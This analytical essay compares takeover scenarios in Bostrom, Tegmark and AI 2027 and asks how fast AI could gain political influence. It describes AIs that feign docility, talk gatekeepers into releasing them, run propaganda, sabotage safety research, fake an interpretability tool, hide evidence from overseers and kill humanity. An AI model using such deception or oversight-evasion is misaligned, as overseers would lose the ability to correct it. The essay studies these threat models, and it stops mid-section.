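# How fast AI gains political influence in takeover and takeoff scenarios

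## What takeover scenarios are and how to read their political timing

An AI takeover scenario describes how control over human society could pass to an AI system, or to a small group of people who command one, so completely that nobody else could take it back. An AI takeoff scenario covers only the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A single document often describes both, because many authors expect a takeoff to give an AI or a small group the means to take over.

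Governments appear in most of these scenarios. For example, ministers take advice from an AI, a president merges the AI companies, or two great powers sign or fail to sign a treaty. Each of these steps takes time, from weeks to decades depending on the scenario.

### Takeover, superintelligence and takeoff

Writers disagree about whether a takeover has to be carried out by AI. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the word only for cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in the process. That definition excludes people who use AI to seize power, as well as a world that grows too complex for anyone to steer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on handling very rapid technological change, lists "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger alongside takeover by AI. The wider sense is more useful for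 political timing, because a scheming AI and a general with an obedient AI would have to get past the same parliaments, courts and ministries. Here, takeover means that an AI, or a small group using AI, gains control that the rest of humanity can no longer reverse. Bales thinks the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to gain an extreme amount of power, and he considers the case for expecting that speculative.

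Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The definition in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, has "virtually all" instead of "every". Cognitive tasks include persuasion, negotiation and drafting laws, so a scenario with superintelligence includes, by definition, an AI with superb political skills, though not necessarily one with political power.

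Takeoff speed is the length of the takeoff period, but sources define "fast" and "slow" differently. In his influential 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The Global Priorities Project counts months as fast and years as slow, so it would call a six-month takeoff fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, adds an economic definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be extremely fast by historical standards.

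Takeoff speed is safer to state in months, with a defined start and end. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how states could verify limits on AI, measures takeoff from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of 18 months for that period at full speed. The end point falls short of superintelligence, which would take longer to reach.

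Bostrom also gave the speed a simple formula, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. Neither measures how fast a government ministry can act.

### Why authors write dated stories, and three ways to read a date

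An abstract argument can skip the question of what happens next, but skipping it in a month-by-month scenario leaves a visible gap. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the AI Futures Project's own drafting. The group wanted the scenario to have the United States and China agree on a pause before either country had an AI that could outperform human programmers. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist, so they went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop it.

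The same piece acknowledges that the form has drawbacks. A story follows one path, and putting "with 38% probability" before each event would be awkward, so well-supported steps and guesses look alike. Vivid detail also makes an outcome seem more likely than it is.

Political steps are the hardest to date. Technical dates can be based on trends in computing power or test scores, but there is no such trend for how fast a cabinet comes to trust an adviser. The AI Futures Project also runs a four-hour tabletop exercise in which 8 to 14 people play out the arrival of advanced AI. According to its *About Us* page, play begins in April 2027 of the group's own scenario because that is the last moment that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, major governments start to consider extreme moves, so the group's confidence ends at about the point where governments begin to matter.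 In some runs, the players' governments never realize what is happening, and power goes to the leading company.

How much a reader can rely on a date in a takeover scenario depends on why the author included it. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to futures studies, sorts scenarios into those about what will happen, what can happen, and how someone could reach a chosen target. Takeover scenarios similarly divide into forecasts, illustrations of a danger, and recommendations.

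The dates in a forecast are claims that can turn out wrong. The best-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, whose stated goal is "predictive accuracy". Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text for readers, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The intervals between events in a forecast deserve more attention than the dates. If everything happens three years later than forecast, a four-month gap between two political steps may stay the same, and it may still be too short.

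An illustration makes a weaker claim. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, offers five scenarios with two endings each, chosen partly to provoke thought, so that policymakers can test their plans against all of them. In one ending, a research collective breaks the safeguards of a freely downloadable model by December 2027, criminal hackers use the uncensored versions, and by the middle of 2028 the United States, the European Union and China have passed harmonised laws against publishing such models. It is fair to object that three legislatures could hardly agree on matching laws in about six months under any circumstances, but beside the point to object that this will probably not happen in 2028.

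A scenario written as a recommendation shows how fast events must move for its plan to work. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the group considers the scenario plausible enough to aim for. A treaty date in such a scenario is a deadline, and is weak evidence of how fast diplomats move.

### Four stages of influence

AI gains influence over a government in stages, and in a given scenario it can get through one stage quickly but make little progress in the next. Four stages are enough to compare scenarios.

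Access means regular contact with the people who make decisions. A lobbyist who gets half an hour with a minister has access, but may well get nothing they asked for.

Trusted advice begins when decision-makers ask for a view and usually rely on it. An example is a finance minister who reads the memo from a longtime chief economist first and seldom has it checked.

Steering means that the adviser changes what is decided. A chief of staff can do this by choosing which options reach the president's desk, even if the president signs every paper. A trusted adviser who recommends what the minister already wanted is not steering. This matches a notion of power that Bales takes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, the ability to get people to do what they would not otherwise do. Steering is hard to see from outside because nobody observes the decision that would have been made without the adviser.

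Control is influence that nobody can undo. A ruling party with a landslide majority has influence but not control, because voters can dismiss it at the next election. It gains control once its own people fill the courts, the election commission and the army command, so that losing a vote no longer removes it from office.

The order is typical, but an author can break it. A coup skips the advice.

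### Four kinds of institutional delay

Institutional delay is the calendar time a political body needs to notice a problem, decide what to do, make the decision lawful, and carry it out.

AI can advance faster than people notice. The International AI Safety Report, a yearly expert assessment, needed two extra updates in October and November 2025 because AI capabilities had advanced too fast for its annual cycle, according to Sarma and colleagues. Those capabilities were publicly visible, and progress inside a company would be harder to spot.

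People can decide faster under pressure, but their decisions may be worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose a reply to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have led to a different and far riskier course. A scenario that shortens the time taken to decide should therefore also include worse decisions.

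A lawful decision often has to wait for a set date. When the United States was racing to approve the first COVID vaccine, a key meeting of the Food and Drug Administration's advisers took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Extra intelligence doesn't shorten a notice period, although a legislature or an emergency power can remove it.

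Putting a decision into practice involves purchasing, installation, training and a slow change of habits. Even *AI 2027*, a fast scenario, includes some of this delay. In it, the Pentagon expands its AI contracts in late 2026, but procurement rules delay actual use. The time adoption takes varies widely. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electricity reached American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. Signing up for a chatbot requires far less change than reorganizing a factory or a ministry around a new technology.

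Slow institutions hinder an AI that needs a government to act, for example by passing a law or handing over a weapons system, but they help an AI that only needs the government to leave it alone.

### Why fast technology need not mean fast politics

AI capabilities and AI's political influence can grow at different speeds. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. On their account, takeoff could be rapid while diffusion is slow, which some researchers find especially worrying because outsiders would see so little of the takeoff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related point about "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but people do not. The effect on people is as if they had slowed down. At a tenfold speed-up, it is as though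 everyone were awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

Subjective time, meaning time as a fast-running AI experiences it, widens the gap further. At fifty times human speed, an AI would have about two years to think and prepare during a 15-day notice period, but the meeting would still take place on the fifteenth day.

However, Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that very capable systems might make their own adoption easier, and some researchers expect commercial and military rivalry to push institutions to rush. How much AI can speed up politics depends on which part of the process is slow. AI can supply analysis or drafting almost at once, but it can do much less to speed up a vote, a notice period or the gradual growth of one person's trust in another. Politics also affects technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of whether AI progress could feed on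 itself, reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Speed also depends on how many people have to change their minds. A head of government, the key ministers and their closest aides make a group of perhaps thirty, and an adviser could talk with each of them every day. A campaign to persuade a whole electorate has to reach millions of people who constantly hear competing views, and must then usually wait for an election before it can change who holds office. A rapid takeoff might make the small group even more useful to influence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that fast technological change gives political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. The paper gives no example and doesn't estimate how long the surge would last, so it is a reason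 to take influence through a small group seriously, but it doesn't show how quickly that could happen.

The short route has its own obstacles. Officials face suspicious colleagues and rival agencies, and they can lose their jobs. Their orders bind others only within the law, so anything the law doesn't yet allow still has to wait for the law to change. An AI might plausibly steer a handful of people within months and still be years away from control, because courts, legislatures and voters could reverse what those people did.

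### Five questions for every scenario

- Who gains influence: an AI, a company, or a person with an AI?
- From what starting position, for example a laboratory's private servers or a contract with a defence ministry?
- Through which channel, such as advice, mass persuasion, money or force?
- How much calendar time does each of the four stages take?
- Which of the four delays does the author keep, shorten or omit?

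Few authors answer all of these outright, so readers have to infer some answers from the gaps between dates. If an AI adviser arrives in March and the cabinet follows it on everything by September, trust and steering together took at most six months, and readers can't be more precise than that. An author can give a delay time on the calendar, or shorten it for a stated reason, such as an emergency law. If the next event happens with neither, the author has omitted the delay, and readers can't tell whether that was an oversight or whether the author believes a crisis would override the usual procedure.

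## Social manipulation in Superintelligence and the media empire in Life 3.0

Two books shaped much of how later authors imagine an AI takeover. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes an AI that escapes its makers and takes over quickly, needing very little from any government. *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, opens with a story in which a small team uses an AI to win elections around the world. The story spans years, although Tegmark stops giving dates at about the point where the elections begin.

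### Bostrom's six superpowers

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether a superintelligent AI that wanted to control the world could do it. He warns readers not to picture it as brilliant at mathematics but hopeless with people, though an early AI might well be like that. An AI that is good enough at improving AI can give itself whatever skills it lacks, including political ones, so it could be politically clumsy for a long time and then become skilled rather suddenly.

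We could infer little from an IQ score about what such a system could do, so Bostrom lists six tasks that matter for gaining power. He says an AI has a "superpower" if it sufficiently excels at one of them.

| Superpower | Skills | What the AI could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Greater intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, victory over intelligent opponents |
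| Social manipulation | Modelling people, manipulation, rhetoric | Human helpers, release from confinement, states and organisations that adopt its preferred course |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, infrastructure, military robots |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Weapons, surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Valuable intellectual work | Money to buy influence, services and hardware |

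Bostrom treats persuading a guard to open a door and persuading a state to change its policy as uses of a single skill, social manipulation. That is reasonable, but the two take very different amounts of calendar time.

For social manipulation, Bostrom requires an AI to be much better at influencing people than they are at resisting. He also compares the AI with the agents it is up against for two of the other five abilities. For the remaining three, intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, the AI's abilities must substantially exceed those of the rest of global civilisation combined. *Superintelligence 8*, a later part of the same reading-group guide, applies this stricter test to all six. Under that test, an AI would have to out-persuade every party, newspaper and lobby on Earth put together, which is a far higher bar than Bostrom sets.

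Bostrom adds that only one agent at a time can hold a given superpower, because the word describes a lead over others. If the government and the opposition each had an equally skilled AI adviser, neither adviser would have the social manipulation superpower, although both might be far more persuasive than any human.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, yet they did not come to control the planet. Davis suggests that a superintelligence might compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse. Bostrom partly avoids this objection by defining superpowers through success at tasks, so anything with the social manipulation superpower is persuasive by definition. But this doesn't settle whether more intelligence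 would make an AI that persuasive. There is some reason to doubt it, since the cleverest person in a government cabinet is often not the most powerful.

### A takeover in four phases

Bostrom's takeover story has four phases, and the AI does no political work in the first two. In the first, the pre-criticality phase, scientists build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, though human programmers still do most of the work. In the second, the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers, and its abilities grow rapidly until it is strongly superintelligent.

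In Bostrom's scenario, the AI begins to act politically, in a loose sense, during covert preparation. It makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and perhaps pretends to be docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it may persuade them to connect it to the internet. It can then earn or steal money, buy services and influence, and recruit people to do physical work for it. For all this it needs access to a few people and some of their trust, and none of them has to work for a government. Bostrom thinks one pliable accomplice would probably be enough.

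Overt implementation starts when the AI is strong enough to stop hiding. It might open with a strike that kills humanity, using weapons the AI has developed and spread in secret. In that case the AI takes control without first advising or steering anyone in office. Bostrom also mentions a more political version, in which the AI hijacks political processes, manipulates financial markets or biases the flow of information, but says such routes "may be unnecessarily slow" compared with machinery that works at molecular speed.

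The few durations in Bostrom's story are for physical processes. In a scenario he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI orders DNA from commercial laboratories, some of which advertised 72-hour turnaround, and needs only one person whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the products. After the takeover, the AI's construction projects might cover the Earth's surface within days or weeks. But Bostrom doesn't say how long the covert preparation phase, when the AI does its persuading, would last. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that this phase could be very long because a digital entity that doesn't age can be patient, and nothing in Bostrom's text rules that out.

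Bostrom uses takeoff speeds to consider how much time governments would have to respond. In a slow takeoff, lasting decades, countries could train experts, try out policies and negotiate treaties. In a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, they could use existing institutions but would not have time to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, lasting minutes to days, they could do little more than carry out a plan made in advance, something like opening the nuclear suitcase. Bostrom does not estimate how long an AI would need to win a government over. The closest he comes is a remark that the turmoil of a moderate takeoff might let small groups wield disproportionate influence.

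One worked example does imply a deadline. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, the point at which the AI itself drives most of its further improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A second project is six months behind. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. If nobody interferes, the follower reaches strong superintelligence in month 18, so the leader is the only project at that level for six months. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to achieve complete world domination. It could then disable its rivals and set up what he calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Six months could be ample time for sabotage but would be very tight for passing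 a treaty through the world's parliaments.

### The AI-box role-plays

The escape is the step in Bostrom's story that depends most on persuasion, and Yudkowsky had already tried to show that it was possible. In 2002 he ran two role-plays in which he played an AI locked in a computer and a volunteer played its gatekeeper. Each volunteer had been confident that no AI could persuade them to let it out.

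The two sides exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could reject any argument, however good, or step out of the role, but had to keep engaging. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or make real threats, and he could not win by a trick, because the gatekeeper had to let the AI out knowingly. Both sides agreed to keep the conversation secret. In the first two rounds, the gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more rounds against people who had put up thousands of dollars, and he won one and lost two.

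Using only text, Yudkowsky persuaded a determined person to let the AI out in three games out of five, each taking roughly an evening. This casts doubt on the idea that a gatekeeper can simply refuse, and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky. But five games with one persuader and self-selected volunteers are very little evidence. Letting the AI out endangered nobody, and because the conversations were secret, nobody else can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds. A gatekeeper might, for instance, have given in because a surprising result would make people take AI risk more seriously, an argument that would be useless to a real AI.

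Even if the result is sound, it applies better to laboratories than to governments. The gatekeeper was alone, had promised to keep talking and could end the game with one irreversible act. A minister can leave the room, ask a colleague or wait a day, and a later cabinet can undo the decision. If five officials all had to agree, and the AI persuaded each of them independently at Yudkowsky's rate of three in five, it would persuade all five about 8% of the time. Real officials influence one another, so persuading the first might make the second easier to persuade, or might alarm the others.

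Bostrom warns that a confined AI might persuade its human gatekeepers to release it. "Human beings are not secure systems," he writes, and he considers limiting the AI to plain text, or even to yes-or-no answers. Heads of government are unlikely to accept an adviser with those limits, since advisers are useful mostly for their explanations.

### From money to government in Life 3.0

Bostrom imagines a leading power that gets other nations to disarm by winning over most of their people with an extremely well-designed propaganda campaign for global unity. He doesn't estimate how long this would take. Tegmark's story, which opens his book and is reprinted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, describes a similar campaign and the business plan behind it.

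The Omega Team is a secretive group inside a technology company. Its AI, Prometheus, starts out poor at most things but very good at designing AI systems. The team stays in charge throughout, so this is a takeover by people using an AI. They spend months setting up shell companies and thousands of false accounts before launching on a Friday at 9 a.m.

| Time after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
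| 1 hour | Prometheus completes its first redesign of itself |
| 5 hours | Its fifth version far exceeds the team's benchmarks |
| First evening | It starts earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and doubles that money every eight hours |
| First weekend | Income reaches about $1 million a day, and Prometheus makes its first animated film |
| 1 week | The team opens a streaming site |
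| 1 month | Revenue reaches $10 million a day |
| 2 months | The site overtakes Netflix |
| 3 months | Revenue passes $100 million a day |
| Within 1 year | Free news channels open around the world |
| Within 2 years | The team's engineers build better computer hardware than anyone has seen |
| About 2 years | The news channels move from winning trust to persuasion |
| No date | Allied parties win landslides, and a private alliance becomes a world government |

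The team chooses media because films are safer to sell than computer games. Games would have been lucrative, but they would have put code written by Prometheus on millions of connected machines, which might have let Prometheus escape.

The team next spends heavily to win trust. Its news channels are free, carry no advertising and lose money by design. They hire excellent reporters and pay members of the public for tips. In politically divided countries, the team runs a separate channel for each side under different apparent owners. Where a government censors the news, the channels comply at first, and Prometheus advises on which politicians to flatter, which to expose and whom to bribe. Companies that the team secretly owns hire laid-off workers for community projects, and local politicians receive donations and a share of the credit. The team gains access to government through these politicians,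 but it most wants the public's trust. Winning that trust takes at least a year, if the channels open near the end of the first year and the persuasion phase begins at the end of the second.

The persuasion is gradual. Documentaries portray old enemies more sympathetically, and online courses become "persuasion sequences", in which each video changes the viewer's opinion a little and leads to the next. Support grows for a platform of seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, military cuts, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Five of them, from tax cuts to open borders, directly weaken states. Parties that adopt the platform then win by landslides in one country after another, with candidates Prometheus picked. The companies' Humanitarian Alliance takes over schools, welfare and infrastructure until its budget is far larger than those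 of all governments combined. A few dictators hold out and lose power in coups or uprisings.

Part of the scenario is undated, but ten years from launch to world government is a fair guess, and would be fast by historical standards. Most democracies hold national elections at least every four or five years. If persuasion begins two years after launch, the last of these countries would not vote until about year seven, and the earliest elections would come before the campaign had much effect. National budgets would then have to shrink, one budget after another, while the Alliance grows.

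The victory also depended on real improvements in people's lives, not just persuasion. According to Tegmark, the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4% of global income, so the companies could make billions of people better off by sharing a modest part of their profits. Polls repeatedly show that voters feel their lives are improving, and they are right. A campaign with only the videos might take much longer or fail.

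### Could one project outrun the world?

In both books, one project gets far ahead of everyone else and stays there. The economist Robin Hanson finds this very hard to believe. He thinks intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which requires thousands of good parts. One small project would have to improve most of those parts faster than the rest of the world does. If better software makes it easier to write more software, everyone benefits, so the leader doesn't get further ahead. A project can keep its discoveries secret, but then it can't sell them and loses income it needs to grow. Hanson compares the idea to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines a single blacksmith forging an industry and using it to rule the town.

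A calculation in *Superintelligence 6* shows how weak the feedback inside an ordinary company can be. If Google made search 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company would save 0.05% of its working time. It would have to improve nearly everything its staff used before the gains began to compound.

Hanson has held to this view. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he points out that firms are already superintelligences of a kind and improve only slowly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning it mostly comes in many small steps, and he puts human-level AI at least a century away. That forecast now looks badly wrong, as does his older remark that people are not very good at writing software that writes software. Still, the objection doesn't depend on slow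 progress, because AI could advance extremely fast at several firms at once without any of them getting far ahead of the others.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that a follower who falls far enough behind finds it harder to copy the leader, like a racing cyclist who has dropped too far back to shelter behind the rider in front. He also notes that an AI has no disgruntled employees who might take its secrets to a competitor. Most importantly, if growth accelerates, a lead of a few months can become an enormous difference in ability, as in the twelve-month example. Yudkowsky adds that people overrate the distance between a dull human and a genius, so an AI that seems to be improving slowly might pass through the whole human range before anyone has adjusted. He also thinks the economic history Hanson relies on has no real precedent for an AI that redesigns itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky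 debated the question at book length, including a live debate in 2011, without reaching agreement.

The objection weakens Tegmark's story more than Bostrom's, because a project that needs political consent has to keep its lead for much longer than one that needs only a laboratory and an accomplice. The Omegas solve the problem of income by selling films and inventions while keeping the machine that makes them secret. But their plan works only if nobody else builds a Prometheus during two years of preparation and several more years of elections. Bostrom lists the gaps between the first and second superpower to master six strategic technologies, such as the fission bomb and the satellite launcher. They range from one to 60 months, and three are four months or less. With a gap that short, a rival could have its own Prometheus before the Omegas' first news channel went on air, and voters would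 then hear opposing messages from two highly skilled persuaders.

The transition Hanson expects would leave institutions more time. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes his estimate that the next great economic transition would last roughly a decade. He considers that plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal problems with an AI's goals, but it is less clear whether it would be enough time for legislatures.

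### Which delays the two books keep

*Superintelligence 6* reports an objection to fast takeoffs from the writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that faster thought would not speed up progress very much because slower processes would soon hold it back. Governments have many slow processes, which Bostrom and Tegmark treat very differently.

Bostrom gives the most attention to whether governments would notice a takeoff. He thinks intelligence agencies could miss it because the subject might seem disreputable or because officials might not understand what they were seeing. Even a correct warning might be ignored. To get President Roosevelt's attention, the physicist Leó Szilárd persuaded a colleague to persuade Einstein to sign a letter about the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt remained sceptical even after the Manhattan Project had reached full scale. Tegmark uses secrecy to remove this delay from his scenario.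 Good lawyers, false suppliers and a disinformation campaign keep governments from ever discovering who owns the companies. This is believable for the first weekend, but much less so after three months, when an unknown firm is earning at a rate of more than $36 billion a year and tax authorities, competitors and spies all have reason to look closely.

People decide very little in Bostrom's takeover, because the AI has already won by the time there is anything to decide. Tegmark's scenario has some of the same delay, which weakens the opposition. Powerful people resist, but events move too fast for them to agree on a response, and each industry lobbies for its own bailout.

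Neither Bostrom nor Tegmark says much about legal procedure. Bostrom writes that a state could "promptly" nationalise a promising project, but he doesn't discuss what law would allow it or how long the courts might take. Tegmark respects the largest legal constraint, that power in a democracy changes hands at elections, but he doesn't say when the elections take place. He also includes no competition authority reviewing the purchase of rival news networks and no broadcasting regulator asking who owns them.

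Bostrom's AI avoids most of the delay in carrying out its plans by building its own molecular machinery. In Tegmark's scenario, human engineers have to learn each new technique before they can use it, so better hardware takes up to two years, and robots replace most manual workers only over the years that follow. The cancer drug that the AI invents also has to go through a phase II trial.

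## AI 2027, where an AI adviser wins over the US government in months

In *AI 2027*, an AI takes over while working for the US government. It needs a fairly small number of senior people in Washington to rely on its advice, whereas Bostrom's AI barely needs officials and Tegmark's Omegas need voters. The AI Futures Project dates most of the political steps to a specific month, or at least a year, so readers can work out how long each one takes.

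Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose successive AI systems are called Agent-1 through Agent-5, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, which trails by a few months. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, the United States continues development and loses control to Agent-5, while in the slowdown ending it pauses to build an AI that humans can check.

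### From the first briefing to the 6–4 vote

In January 2027 a few dozen officials know what Agent-2 can do. In February OpenBrain shows it to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the government's AI Safety Institute, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could still stop the company. The officials care most about hacking, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President's advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it. Then China steals Agent-2, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

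In AI 2027, the US government notices the technology after one round of briefings but takes another six months to understand it. In May the President sees an early version of Agent-3, and his advisers agree that human-level AI is probably imminent but not on what would follow. The White House grasps the situation only in August, when AI already dominates AI research. In his Astral Codex Ten summary, Scott Alexander has the government waking up in early 2027. Both dates make sense, because officials worry about cyberwarfare in February and about superintelligence in August.

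In August, officials consider plans to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals, bomb China's, and shut down any data centre where an AI behaves suspiciously. Many people have flattered the President and later betrayed him. He wonders whether the AIs are doing the same, and in the race ending they are.

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. Safety researchers find inconclusive signs that it is sabotaging their work and write a memo. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. Congress sends subpoenas to officials, executives and researchers, 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem, and European leaders demand a pause.

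The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs off when employees protest. The safety researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

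In *AI 2027*, a leak, a national scandal, the creation of an oversight committee and its most important decision all happen within one month. This is very fast, but more plausible than it sounds, because the government creates the committee by amending its existing contract with OpenBrain instead of passing a new law, and only ten people vote. If two of the six members who voted against slowing down had switched sides, the result would have been the 6–4 vote that begins the slowdown ending.

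### Agent-5 in Washington

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. In November, OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5 inside the company. Agent-5 can read the company's emails and chat messages, and it soon becomes better at office politics than any group of humans. It works out what evidence would alarm the Oversight Committee and makes sure none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives correct results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted and lets Agent-5 work on products, military research and lobbying.

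AI 2027 presents this as easy persuasion, partly because the committee had decided "months ago" that things were probably fine. But its own timeline puts the vote only the month before, so the committee has had at most two quiet months, and perhaps only a few weeks.

China's leader, who fears both American power and his own AI, offers large concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the President shouldn't stop when he is winning, and he agrees.

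In December, Cabinet-level officials, the most powerful members of Congress and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly. It appears on video as a charming avatar, and almost everyone with access spends hours with it every day. People who refuse to use it lose ground to rivals who do. Separate copies handle classified material, but Agent-5 has left itself ways to pass on useful secrets. It begins to adjust its advice and broker favours, for example by mentioning that a senator might support an official's plans in return for help with her own. Within a few months, it is a trusted adviser to most senior officials.

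By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. It has told the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the generals have put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. China's AI has made the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI plans factory construction and the usual rules don't apply. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

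In 2029 the US and China agree to stop the arms race and replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the goals of both old AIs. In early 2030 it gets permission to expand into areas where people live. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

### How long each stage of influence takes

| Stage | When Agent-5 or its successor reaches it | Time since OpenBrain deployed Agent-5 internally |
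|---|---|---|
| Access | December 2027 | About 1 month |
| Trusted advice | "Within a few months" of December 2027 | Roughly 3 to 6 months |
| Steering | Begins in December 2027, nearly complete by mid-2028 | 1 month to begin, about 7 months to be nearly complete |
| Control | Between January 2028 and late 2029 | 2 months to 2 years |

The hardest date to pin down is when the AIs gain control. AI 2027 says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. But in that same month, Agent-5 decides against a coup because people could probably still "pull the plug". This probably means that people can still physically stop Agent-5 for some time after December but no longer will, since everyone who could give the order asks Agent-5 for advice first. That is an extreme form of steering, and a scandal or a stubborn general might still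 reverse it. By 2029, everyone knows that the AIs would win a fight, so nobody could undo their influence even if they wanted to. Robots give the AIs this stronger form of control, and building them takes much longer than gaining people's trust.

Counting from November 2027 also overstates how quickly Agent-5 gains influence, because it benefits from trust that earlier systems earned. From June, Agent-3 increasingly advises OpenBrain on strategy, including how to handle the government, and the staff become less sceptical as its short-term advice proves good. After the first White House briefing in February 2027, officials take ten months to start talking to an AI adviser regularly and about sixteen to accept nearly everything it recommends, which is still very quick for a government.

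### The skill of a typical lobbyist

Superpersuasion is the ability to persuade people far better than the best human persuaders can. In its strongest form, it can convince almost anyone of almost anything. AI 2027 deliberately leaves this form out because many readers would scoff at the idea of text on a screen hacking a person's brain and turning them against their country. Its writers' own answer is "Well, maybe!", but they aren't sure that even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person, so the story doesn't depend on it.

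AI 2027 claims that its plot would still make sense even if Agent-5 had only the political skill and charisma of a typical corporate lobbyist. In the scenario, Agent-5 gives better and faster advice than anyone else, so officials have good reason to keep asking it. Many important people already believe that OpenBrain's systems are safe, and Agent-5 can supply endless evidence for that view. Officials also have other things to worry about, such as voters, jobs, the opposition party and China.

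The claim holds up well for several of the most important decisions. The committee had already voted to continue, the generals feared China, and the President wanted to win, so a competent lobbyist could have pushed them the rest of the way. But this also means some of Agent-5's early victories involve little steering, because the humans might well have made the same choices without it.

Other parts of the story need much more than a lobbyist's skill. Suspicious people "mellow out" after long conversations with Agent-5, and workers are happy to be replaced because it manages the transition so well. No lobbyist could build the fake mind-reading tool. Agent-5 also has a much stronger position than a lobbyist. Officials discount a lobbyist's advice because they know who pays for it, but they think of Agent-5 as their own employee. It advises rival offices at the same time, and its copies can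 share what they learn.

So modest persuasive skill may be enough, but only if the adviser is extraordinarily useful and has extraordinary access. Doubting that AI can talk people into things is therefore a weaker objection to the scenario than doubting that a Cabinet would spend hours a day with one company's product, or that all its members would choose the same one.

### Sixty days as eight years

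Agent-4 thinks at about 50 times human speed, so the authors write that a year passes every week among its copies. Converting a delay into subjective time takes one multiplication:

subjective time = calendar time × speed relative to a human

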